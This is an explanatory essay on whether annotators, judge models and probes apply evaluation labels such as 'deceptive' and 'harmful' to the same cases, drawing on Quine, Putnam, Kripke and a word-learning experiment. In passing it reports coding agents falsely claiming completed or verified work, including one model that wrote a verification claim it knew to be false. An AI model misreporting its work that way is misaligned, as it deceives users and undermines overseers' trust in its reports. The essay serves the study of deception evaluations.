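# Whether Annotators and AI Models Mean the Same Thing by an Evaluation Label

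## What an evaluation label takes for granted

An evaluation label is a word or category, such as "deceptive", "harmful" or "helpful", that someone assigns to an item in a test of an AI system. Most of these tests concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Developers and outside researchers collect a model's responses, label each one and publish the share with a given label. Readers take that share as a fact about the model, such as how often it deceives people.

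The labels come from people (*annotators*), from *judge models*, which are language models that assign labels by following written instructions, and from *concept probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A published score measures what it appears to measure only if all of them identify the same property and that property is the one the test's designer had in mind. A long record of matching labels is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because different properties can produce identical labels on every item tried so far.

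The *referent* of a label is the property it picks out. Its *extension* is the set of all cases to which it applies, including those nobody has examined yet. A *construct* is a property, such as intelligence or deceptiveness, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from scores. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, though theorists differ over what that requires. A test can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, two annotators who mark every false statement "deceptive" will agree perfectly, but if the designer cares only about lies, both will be wrong about every honest mistake.

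### From intention to score

Problems with an evaluation label often start before anyone applies it, when a designer has to turn a property into something countable. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide this process into a phenomenon, a task that should bring it out, a metric, and a claim about the result. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) from conference papers published from 2018 to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon, and the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

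The later steps are easiest to follow in a single instance. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests whether models deceive people during software development. Its designers ran seven models on 720 tasks each, which gave 5,040 open-ended responses that no answer key could score. Human annotators labeled a sample. The designers compared the labels of three candidate judge models with the human ones in order to pick a judge, and the judge then labeled the responses. The score is

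$$\text{deception rate} = \frac{N_{\text{deceptive}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The arithmetic is trivial, but the numerator depends on every earlier step.

Much of a label's definition is in its *rubric*, the written instructions for when to apply it. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, a message to the user counts as deceptive if it materially misleads about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome, judged against the record of what the agent did. The rubric excludes honest uncertainty, open refusal, admitted incompleteness, and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to distrust. The designers say they have no access to the agent's intent, but the last exclusion depends on what the model was in a position to know, and their test for concealment requires that the model knew the fact it withheld. An annotator who skims those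 clauses will apply the label to a different set of cases than one who reads them closely.

Researchers who also want a probe record the model's activations on responses that are already labeled, then fit a classifier to predict the labels from those activations, so the probe depends on how the labelers applied the labels.

The finished set of labels is often called "ground truth". As Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue in *Position* (2026), the phrase hides choices about who defines the labels and who applies them, and different choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. After the researchers regrouped the same pixels into five coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. The right set of labels depends on which terrains a mission planner needs to tell apart.

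### Four assumptions behind the number

Anyone who takes a deception rate to show how often a model deceives assumes that the annotators understand the label as the evaluation's designer does. A designer who wants to catch lies may choose the label "deceptive", but annotators who use that word for any misleading answer will follow their own usage wherever the rubric leaves room for interpretation.

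The reader also assumes that the annotators all understand the label the same way. If they don't, the majority label on an item depends partly on which annotators happened to see it.

If a judge model did most of the labeling, it has to apply the label to the same cases as the annotators would. Two automatic judges can apply a label to different cases without either misreading the text, as happened in *Just Ask Jev* (2026). The paper compares a detector, Jev, with the reference judge of MASK, a benchmark that checks a model's statements under pressure against its answers to neutral questions. In one part of MASK, the model continues a user's draft that contains a falsehood. Jev flagged 13 items there that the reference judge had not labeled as lies. In 11 of them, the reference judge had found "no commitment" on the model's part, while Jev treated extending the false claim as asserting it.

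Using a probe requires an even stronger assumption, that it responds to the intended property and not to anything else that accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes and found that many strongly tracked something else, such as whether the response complied with an instruction.

### One label, three properties

Take the label "deceptive". At least three properties have a fair claim to be its referent:

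- **D1**: the statement is false.
- **D2**: the system represents the statement as false.
- **D3**: the system makes the statement in order to produce a false belief.

"Represents" is a cautious substitute for "believes", since it is unclear what counts as belief in a language model. D1, D2 and D3 are *rival referents*, which are different properties that the same word might refer to and that coincide in many cases. The table applies them to six cases, most involving a coding agent that reports on its tests.

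| Case | Example | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | The tests passed. The agent saw this and reports a pass. | No | No | No |
| Plain lie | The tests failed. The agent saw this and reports a pass so that the user will accept the work. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | The tests failed. The agent misread the log and reports a pass. | Yes | No | No |
| Misleading truth | The agent ran only two easy tests and reports that every test it ran passed, so that the user will think the whole suite did. | No | No | Yes |
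| Role play | A user asks the model to speak as a flat-earther, and it replies that the Earth is flat. | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A lie that happens to be true | The tests passed. The agent misread the log as a failure and reports a pass so that the user will accept the work. | No | Yes | Yes |

D3 concerns what the statement is for, so an attempt to mislead counts even when it fails, as it does in the last row.

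The cell is disputed because two groups of researchers start from D2 but disagree about whose belief matters. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case its answer is not a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against the beliefs of the model's default assistant persona, so they count the flat-earther's answer as a lie. They use this standard because users see the same wrong content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

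Published definitions differ in which of the three columns they match. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is close to pure D2. It targets statements that the model believes to be false, and it leaves out deceptive intent and misleading truths. Cooney and colleagues combine D1 and D2 by requiring both that the statement be false and that the model believe it false. Read literally, their definition excludes a statement that the model believes false but that happens to be true. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, with no requirement of intent. This definition covers both honest mistakes and misleading truths, and it matches none of the three columns.

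The same sentence can fall under one, two or all three. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible but false sentence, in which case only D1 applies. It may have the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement; if it represents the claim as false, D2 applies as well. Or it may pursue an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged, and then D3 applies too. The words are identical in each case, so a labeler who sees only the words can apply D1 but has to guess whether D2 and D3 apply.

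Researchers who want to use D2 therefore need a stand-in for belief. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent whose employer would gain from denying a refund. It first asks the same model a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to the refund, and scores only the cases the model gets right. *DecepEval* (2026) instead uses the record of the agent's work. A failed tool call is not itself deception, but claiming success after receiving the error message is. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models to rate how likely their own answers are to be correct, but warns that these self-reports do not establish an internal belief. These stand-ins may not agree with one another.

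Suppose that a dataset consists of 500 plain truths and 500 plain lies. The three columns of the table are the same in those two rows, so three annotators who mean D1, D2 and D3 respectively will hand in the same 1,000 labels. A judge model that follows any one of the definitions will score 100% against all three annotators, and researchers will get the same probe whichever annotator's labels they fit it to. No statistic computed from the labels can show which definition an annotator means, even if the dataset grows by a million items of the same two kinds.

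What does help is a *separating case*, one on which the rivals give different labels. An honest mistake splits D1 from D2 and D3, and a misleading truth splits D3 from D1 and D2, so those two cases are enough to tell all three apart. Until someone includes them, the data suffer from *underdetermination*: they fit several referents, though further evidence could decide. (Some philosophers defend a stronger thesis, that no possible evidence would.)

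Real datasets resemble the 500-and-500 example more than one might hope. All 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabricated content, but only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses mainly on them. Even careful design can remove separating cases. For one of their test sets, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. This is a sensible way to make sure that a wrong answer under a lie-inducing prompt is a lie, but it also removes the honest mistakes that would show whether a detector had learned D2 or only D1.

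The difference has already cast doubt on published results. Researchers often train a model to assert something false, then use its assertions as examples of lies to test a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues object that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat it automatically. They surveyed seven families of such models, found limited evidence in most of them that the models still believed otherwise, and concluded that the labels in earlier tests may be unreliable.

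### What a claim of "less deceptive" amounts to

This bears on the claims that developers make when they release a model. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026), the document in which the developer reports its tests of the model, describes an evaluation named "Coding Deception". It tracks how often a model makes "misleading representations" in its final response to a coding task, including false reports of finished actions, of access to tools, or of verification. At the highest reasoning setting, the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was four times Astra's. That definition doesn't mention what the model believes or intends. If, to use invented numbers, the older model produced 70 honest misreports and 10 lies per thousand tasks, and the newer one produced 10 of each, the rate would fall fourfold, from 80 to 20, even though the newer model lied as often as the older one.

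There is no evidence that Astra's improvement had this makeup. OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit dishonest behavior, and at least some of Sol's misreports were lies in the sense of D2. In one case described in the OpenAI card for GPT-5.6, Sol wrote into a research draft that an equation had passed verification, though it knew otherwise. But the published rate doesn't show what the improvement consisted of, and how much that matters depends on which of OpenAI's two reasons for running the test is at issue. The first is that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with human supervision. Honest misreports also interfere, so a lower rate is good for supervision under any of the three readings. The second is that deception may be a proxy for a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. A drop in careless errors would be little evidence that this tendency had weakened.

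The name of a label doesn't reliably show what it covers either. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, classifies misleading claims about the model's own capabilities as "hallucination" but a false report of tool access in a coding task as deception.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports separate scores for some of these properties. A judge model rates about 4,100 simulated sessions on several dozen labels. "False completion claims" covers saying that a task is complete or verified when it is not, which is near D1. "User deception" means unprompted, intentional deception of users, which is near D3. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than earlier models. Anthropic describes its user deception score, among others, as broadly similar to those of recent models. Anthropic introduces the whole group of results by calling the model "somewhat more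 honest".

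## Why a record of use does not settle what a word refers to

Splitting one label into several, as Anthropic does, helps only if everyone who applies the new labels understands them as the designer does. The evidence for that is also a record of who applied which word to what, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how much such a record can establish. Sometimes they argue only that the record is incomplete, so a new case could contradict a reading that has worked so far. At other times they make the much stronger claim that even a record of every possible case would leave a word's referent open. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both begin with rival readings that fit everything observed. Only the first problem can make a score wrong, since in the second the rival readings agree on every possible case.

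### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. To do this, the linguist must first guess which responses mean yes and no. Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own remarks back to them and seeing which response usually follows.

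Suppose every test succeeds, and the speaker would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations in which the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?". In Quine's terms, the two sentences then have the same *stimulus meaning*, which covers every stimulation that would prompt agreement or disagreement, including those that never occur, and so is more complete than any real record of use. Even so, "gavagai" might still apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits, such as a foot still attached to the rabbit. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't distinguish them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

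The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A speaker who means whole rabbits should say yes, and one who means rabbit parts should say no. But the linguist also has to translate "the same as". If the speaker's expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who means rabbit parts will also say yes.

Critics have looked for sentences in which the odd readings fail. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) cites attempts by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, and a repair on Quine's behalf by Crispin Wright. Evans argued, roughly, that if "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If they don't agree, the reading looks wrong. Defending it then requires reinterpreting another word. A defender of Quine can say that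 the speakers' word for "white" means "part of a white animal", but then has to explain what it means when they apply it to a shell.

Milder cases occur in real languages. Quine's example in *Ontological Relativity* (a 1968 lecture) is a Japanese phrase for "five oxen", which consists of a numeral, a classifier for animals and a noun. A translator can take the noun to mean "ox" and the classifier to be part of the numeral, or take the noun to mean "cattle" and the classifier to mean "head of". The whole phrase means "five oxen" either way.

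In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist trying to work out whether a speaker's word "Gavagai" means "rabbit". A local fly often accompanies rabbits, which the speaker knows and the linguist doesn't. When both glimpse something in the grass with the fly nearby, the speaker will agree to "Gavagai?" but the linguist won't agree to "Rabbit?". They respond differently because the speaker knows more about rabbits, and Quine saw no general experimental way to separate knowledge of a word from knowledge of the things it applies to. Likewise, two annotators who disagree about whether some medical advice is "harmful" may mean the same thing by the word but hold different beliefs about medicine.

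### Rearranging three transcripts

Quine's *Ontological Relativity* shows how to reinterpret every word at once. A *proxy function* pairs each object with exactly one other thing, its proxy. The translator then takes each name to refer to the proxy of its usual bearer, and each predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it usually applies to. Hilary Putnam's version, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), uses a *permutation*, a one-to-one rearrangement of the objects themselves. The proof is in an appendix, and Iseda's *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (1997) illustrates it with three words and five objects.

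Three transcripts of a coding agent's work are enough to show how the permutation works. Transcript 1 contains a plain lie, transcript 2 an honest mistake, and transcript 3 a plain truth. Their names are "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma". The permutation maps transcript 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | 1 | 2 |
| "Beta" | 2 | 3 |
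| "Gamma" | 3 | 1 |
| "is deceptive" | {1} | {2} |
| "contains a false statement" | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| "is longer than" | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1) |

On the permuted reading, "Alpha" refers to the honest mistake, and "is deceptive" applies only to the honest mistake. A simple sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing named, so "Alpha is deceptive" is true on this reading.

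| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha is deceptive | 1 in {1} | 2 in {2} | True |
| Beta is deceptive | 2 in {1} | 3 in {2} | False |
| Gamma is deceptive | 3 in {1} | 1 in {2} | False |
| Alpha contains a false statement | 1 in {1, 2} | 2 in {2, 3} | True |
| Beta contains a false statement | 2 in {1, 2} | 3 in {2, 3} | True |
| Gamma contains a false statement | 3 in {1, 2} | 1 in {2, 3} | False |

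"Alpha is longer than Beta" also stays true, since the pair (1, 2) has become (2, 3), which is on the permuted list.

This is no accident of the example. Write $f$ for the permutation, $r(N)$ for the ordinary referent of a name $N$, and $E(P)$ for the ordinary extension of a predicate $P$. Since $f$ never sends two objects to the same place,

$$r(N) \in E(P) \iff f(r(N)) \in f[E(P)]$$

where $f[E(P)]$ is the set of things that $f$ reaches from members of $E(P)$. The same holds for pairs. Sentences with "and", "or" and "not" depend only on the truth values of their parts, so they don't change either. Nor do sentences with "every" and "some", because the permutation leaves the collection of transcripts as it was. "Exactly one transcript is deceptive" remains true, though a different transcript makes it true.

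A property determines the set {2}, so the set is not just a wrong list. If the transcripts are arranged in a circle, the permuted "is deceptive" means "comes right after a deceptive transcript". "Alpha is deceptive" then means that transcript 2 comes right after a deceptive one, which is true exactly when transcript 1 is deceptive. So the two readings would still agree if transcript 1 were honest. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives a more everyday example, in which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend and "runs" applies to anyone who is the best friend of a runner. If no two people share a best friend, "Asa runs" is true exactly when Asa runs. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, but "A cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary reading.

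The reinterpretation has to change what the names refer to as well as what "is deceptive" applies to. If we reassign "is deceptive" to {2} but leave the names alone, "Alpha is deceptive" becomes false, so this reading plainly conflicts with the annotator's labels.

### When a score can be wrong

A complete permutation changes no labels. The spreadsheet has a row for Alpha marked "deceptive" and two unmarked rows, so the deception rate is one in three on either reading. The two readings would still give the same rate after a million more transcripts, provided that the permutation covers them too. Someone who attributed the permuted reading to an annotator would predict the same click on every transcript that could come up. The difference can't mislead a developer who uses the score to decide whether to release a model.

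Nelson Goodman gives a different kind of example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defines the word *grue* using a chosen future date. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses conflict about emeralds first examined after that date, since one predicts that they will be green and the other that they will be blue.

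Goodman pointed out that whether the definition of "grue" or "green" mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date is not a reason to dismiss "grue." Let *bleen* cover things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's problem was about induction. He asked why past cases support one generalization and not the other, and answered that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

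For evaluation labels the lesson carries over without any artificial date. On a test set of plain lies and plain truths, annotators who mean D1 (the statement is false) will agree perfectly with a designer who means D2 (the system represents it as false). Suppose that the next thousand reports contain 40 lies and 60 honest mistakes. The annotators mark 100 as deceptive, and the designer announces that the model lies in 10% of its reports, when the true figure is 4%. (The numbers are invented.)

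Saul Kripke turned a case like Goodman's into a problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A skeptic asks how they know that by "plus" they have always meant addition and not *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

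All of a person's past answers fit both addition and the skeptic's alternative rule. They might reply that they learned a general rule, which was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result, but the skeptic can then ask what they meant by "count". They might instead appeal to their dispositions, saying they would have answered 125 to 68 + 57 if asked earlier. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and they have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. More importantly, what someone means determines how they ought to answer, which may differ from how they are disposed to answer. The skeptic concludes that there was never any fact about which rule they meant. In the reply that Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein, people may say that someone means addition if that person's answers stand up to the community's checks, even if no private fact backs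 this up.

Kripke's example thus raises both problems. "Plus" and "quus" give different answers to 68 plus 57, so the answer 125 is evidence against "quus", just as a blue emerald would be evidence against the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who meant "quus" could have given that answer by mistake. Likewise, an annotator who marks an honest mistake as deceptive may mean D1, or may mean D2 and have misread the log. Checking a few more cases, or asking the annotator why they chose the label, will usually show which. The skeptic's conclusion that there is no fact about which one they mean is a separate problem.

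### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Quine thought readers had made too much of "gavagai". *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (Quine, 1970) calls it at best an example of the inscrutability of terms. As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" has a perfectly good translation. Quine's argument that sentences also lack a unique translation begins with physics. Past observations don't settle which physical theory is true, because a future observation could conflict with it. Past and future observations together don't settle it either, because some relevant events will go unobserved. Quine believed that even all possible observations would be consistent with two theories that contradict each other.

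Even if we can already translate a foreign physicist's observation reports, we might accept theory A ourselves and still be free to translate the physicist as believing theory A or theory B. If both translations are about equally smooth, asking more questions won't help, because we would have to translate the answers by one scheme or the other. Quine didn't expect brain physiology to help either, and he doubted that it even makes sense to ask which theory the physicist really believes. He directed the argument only at people who agree that even all possible observations would not settle physics. Anyone who thinks they would can reject the argument at its first step.

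In Quine's discussion of physics, "underdetermined" covers all three degrees. For evaluation labels, the mildest degree is the one that matters, because further cases could decide between rival readings. *Indeterminacy of reference* is the claim that nothing could decide, because there is no fact to discover. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* draws the same line, though it considers only rivals that no possible evidence could separate. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one of them true, and indeterminate if none does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine's skepticism is not about the limits of our knowledge, since there is no fact for the linguist in the jungle to miss.

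Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate does not make a deception score meaningless. If the permutation argument works at all, it applies to "temperature" and "rabbit" as much as to "deceptive", and people still rely on thermometers. Quine's own view of reference was also deflationary. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), he took the statement that another person's "rabbit" refers to rabbits to mean only that a workable translation pairs their word with ours. Two annotators pass that test if their labels would match on every possible transcript, but having matched on a thousand plain lies and plain truths does not guarantee that they pass it.

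### What else could tie a word to its referent

Those who reject indeterminacy usually look for something besides the record of use to settle what a word refers to. Kripke and Putnam proposed the word's history. On Kripke's account of names, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name intending to use it for the same thing, and a chain of such uses leads back to the thing itself. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued that speakers in identical psychological states can refer to different things. His best-known example is a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet had the same ideas about "water", but each was talking about the liquid on their own planet.

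This looks decisive against the permuted reading. "Alpha" refers to transcript 1 because someone gave that name to transcript 1, and transcript 2 played no part in the naming. It works less well for "gavagai", because whenever a rabbit causes someone to speak, its stages and parts are involved too. And every sample of green things collected so far is also a sample of grue things, so contact with the sample alone doesn't determine how a new thing must resemble it for the word to apply. For water, Putnam's answer was that the new thing must have the same underlying nature as the sample.

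Putnam later argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that the causal reply fails even where it looks strongest, because a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". The theory's sentences contain the word "causes", and a permutation can reinterpret that word along with the rest. The sentence "The referent of 'Alpha' caused people to use the name" will then be true on the permuted reading as well, with transcript 2 standing in the permuted relation to the name. To rule this out, "causes" would already have to refer to one particular relation, and Putnam asked what could make it do so.

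The best answer is still the one David Lewis gave in 1984. A causal theorist holds that causation itself fixes what words refer to, not the truth of a *sentence* about causes. Similarly, a fingerprint belongs to the finger that left it, however we reinterpret the word "left" in the police report. David Leech Anderson (1993), in *What is the Model-Theoretic Argument?*, replies that Putnam never required the causal theory's own statements to fix reference, which would beg the question. On Anderson's reading, Putnam was deriving an absurdity from his opponents' assumptions. But the absurdity follows only if nothing except theory and observation limits how we may interpret a language, and a causal theorist denies that. The permutation shows only that true sentences don't fix reference by themselves, which leaves open whether something else does.

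Putnam never concluded that "cat" might refer to dogs. In *Models and Reality* he blamed the idea that a language's use could be complete while its interpretation was still undecided: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." In a later essay, *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he maintained that the argument contained no mistake, but that some of its assumptions, nearly universal in philosophy since Descartes, had to be given up.

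Lewis also proposed a constraint called *eligibility*, under which a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit its use about equally well. Natural properties, such as having a certain mass or electric charge, mark real similarities between things. Gerrymandered properties, such as being grue, are much less natural. The constraint favors green over grue, addition over quaddition, and being deceptive over coming right after something deceptive. But it requires an objective ranking of properties, which Goodman would not have accepted, and the most natural candidate may not be the one people care about. D1 may well be the simplest of the three readings, because it needs no account of what a machine believes, but that is a poor reason to think that a designer who worries about lying means D1.

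Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, argued that an interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards (the principle of *charity*). In the simplest cases, the interpreter also has to take speakers' sentences to be about whatever prompts both speaker and interpreter to agree. Someone who says "Asa runs" whenever Asa runs is probably talking about that. As Williams explains, though, Davidson tested a theory of meaning by the conditions it gives for the truth of whole sentences, and the permuted theories give the right conditions. Davidson accepted that there is no fact about what "Asa" refers to, and that reference is only a device for working out when sentences are true. This is not a problem for an evaluator, since a deception rate depends only on when "This transcript is deceptive" is true. But shared causes don't distinguish D1 from D2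 either if everything prompting the label so far has been both false and known to be false.

Ruth Millikan and others have looked to biology for an answer. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive. Millikan answered Kripke's skeptic with the example of male hoverflies, which turn in flight to intercept females. Their past flights fit many rules, including some that would send them elsewhere in situations they have never met. Millikan concludes that they follow the rule that leads to interception, because only that rule explains how their ancestors reproduced.

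Fodor objected that evolution has a limited record too. Frogs snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, so a frog that aimed at flies and a frog that aimed at dark specks would have eaten equally well. It is a separate question whether an evolutionary account of meaning could extend to a language model, which has a training history instead of ancestors.

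### A label with no natural kind behind it

It is harder to settle what "harmful" refers to than what "water" refers to. Suppose a user says they are locked out of their house, and a model correctly explains how to pick the lock. One annotator calls an answer harmful if someone ends up worse off because of it, and so doesn't label this one harmful. Another does, because they call an answer harmful if it could help someone do damage. Both would agree that a cake recipe is harmless and that bomb-making instructions someone used in an attack are harmful.

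Putnam's account of "water" is little help, because it relies on samples with a common hidden nature. A chemist can discover that a clear liquid isn't water, but laboratory work won't reveal a hidden nature shared by bomb instructions, slurs and bad medical advice. Deference, the intention to use a word as someone else uses it, does carry over to labels. Annotators who mean by "harmful" whatever the designer means can be wrong about the lock-picking answer even if they all agree. Eligibility, the preference for more natural meanings, rules out only contrived definitions, such as "harmful if written before 2027 and harmless afterwards". The two annotators' definitions are both short and sensible, and neither is plainly more natural.

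Charity helps us form hypotheses about what an annotator means. If we read the second annotator as meaning "could help someone do damage", all of their labels are correct, and we can test that reading on a new case. But charity can also hide ignorance. An annotator who doesn't label advice to take aspirin after heavy drinking "harmful" might use the word only for malicious answers, or might not know that the combination can cause stomach bleeding. We would learn more about which explanation is right by asking them about aspirin than by collecting another hundred labels.

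Function helps most in settling what a label refers to, if it means the purpose someone introduced the label for rather than a biological function. A company that wants to stop dangerous answers before they reach the public needs the second annotator's definition, because nobody has been hurt yet. A regulator counting injuries needs the first annotator's definition. OpenAI's two reasons for measuring deception in coding tasks, protecting supervision and spotting a disregard for safety, also require different definitions.

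Deference and purpose both depend on what the designer meant, and the designer may never have thought about locks. If so, there may be no fact yet about whether the answer is harmful in the designer's sense. This gap is much more ordinary than Quine's, and the designer can close it by adding one sentence to the rubric.

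## Two experimental tests of whether concepts match

When two readings of a word disagree about a possible case, asking a speaker about that case should show which reading is right. It is hard to measure how well this works for a word like "harmful", because nobody has a complete and correct list of what the word applies to. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, avoided this problem by inventing the words, so they knew what each one meant and could check every translation a learner produced.

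In a second kind of test, researchers collect judgments of how similar various things are, for example from people and from a model, without asking about words. They then look for the pairing of items that makes the two sets of judgments agree best. This needs less cooperation from the speakers, but it reveals less about what any particular word refers to.

### Choosing the scene that separates two meanings

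Cordella and Cappelli use "kangaroo" for any word that a learner has attached to the wrong meaning without noticing. The term comes from a story, probably untrue, that James Cook's expedition asked what an unfamiliar animal was called and wrote down "kangaroo" without knowing how the speaker had understood the question.

Their world has 32 scenes, such as "two red triangles, moving fast". Each scene has one to four triangles or circles, which are red or blue and either moving fast or still. The learner registers only whether the number is odd or even. Two vocabularies divide these scenes in incompatible ways.

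| Vocabulary | Words | Meanings |
|---|---|---|
| First | KEPO, KIMU | triangle, circle |
| First | KARI, KOLA | red, blue |
| First | KESU, KANO | fast, still |
| Second | ZUMU, ZAKA | red and fast, red and still |
| Second | ZIBO, ZEFU | blue and fast, blue and still |
| Second | TAK, TIN | even, odd |

The second vocabulary has no word for shape and no word that means just "red". Claude Haiku 4.5 used the first vocabulary and GPT-4o-mini used the second. The learner, a script with no language model, had to write a dictionary of the second vocabulary. In most of the experiments, a small program that applied that vocabulary perfectly replaced GPT-4o-mini. Ten runs with GPT-4o-mini itself gave identical results.

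The script starts with 32 candidate meanings for each word. Eight are single features, such as "red", and 24 combine two features of different kinds, such as "red and fast". After each scene, the script keeps only the candidates that are true of the scene if the speaker used the word, or false of it if the speaker didn't.

Suppose the learner is trying to work out "ZUMU" and sees these four scenes.

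| Scene | Does the speaker say "ZUMU"? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| One fast red triangle | Yes | 10: any one or two of "triangle", "red", "fast" and "odd" |
| Two still red circles | No | 9: "red" alone drops out |
| One fast blue triangle | No | 3: "red and triangle", "red and fast", "red and odd" |
| Two fast red triangles | Yes | 2: "red and triangle", "red and fast" |

The two remaining candidates agree on 24 of the 32 scenes and differ only on fast red circles and still red triangles. More fast red triangles or blue scenes won't help the learner choose between them, because both candidates are true of the former and false of the latter. If the learner asks about a fast red circle, the speaker says "ZUMU", which rules out "red and triangle".

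A learner that picks scenes at random may never reach one of those eight. Cordella and Cappelli's script instead looks for the scene that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. If $n$ candidates remain and $V$ of them are true of a scene, the scene's score is

$$\min(V,\; n - V)$$

In the example, a fast red triangle scores $\min(2, 0) = 0$ and a fast red circle scores $\min(1, 1) = 1$. If ten candidates remain, a scene that splits them five and five removes five whatever the speaker says, whereas a nine-to-one split may remove only one.

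Before each test scene, the script records a prediction of whether the speaker will use the word. It predicts yes if any remaining candidate translation is true of the scene. It accepts a translation only after a full round of correct predictions. It also requires at least one pair of scenes that differ in a single feature, where the speaker uses the word for one scene and not the other.

This rule is strict enough that the script can't immediately accept some words whose meanings it has worked out. For example, the script predicts that the speaker will say "ZUMU" for a motionless red triangle because "red and triangle" is still on its list of possible meanings. When the speaker doesn't say it, only the correct meaning is left, but the failed prediction bars the script from accepting the word in that round. The script therefore retests the failed words in a second round, and this time at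 least one of its correct predictions must be that the word *will* appear.

Cordella and Cappelli ran each version of the procedure 50 times, with six words to translate per run.

| Test scenes | Second round? | Correct words per run | Wrong words per run | Unresolved words per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 4.18 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Random | Yes | 4.36 | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| Chosen | No | 4.06 | 0 | 1.94 |
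| Chosen | Yes | 4.72 | 0 | 1.28 |

With random scenes and no second round, 12 of the 50 runs ended with at least one wrong translation. With chosen scenes and a second round, none did, though these runs used about six more scenes each. Zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of runs. The choice of scenes accounts for the difference, since runs with chosen scenes and no second round also had no wrong translations. The second round increased the number of words translated correctly.

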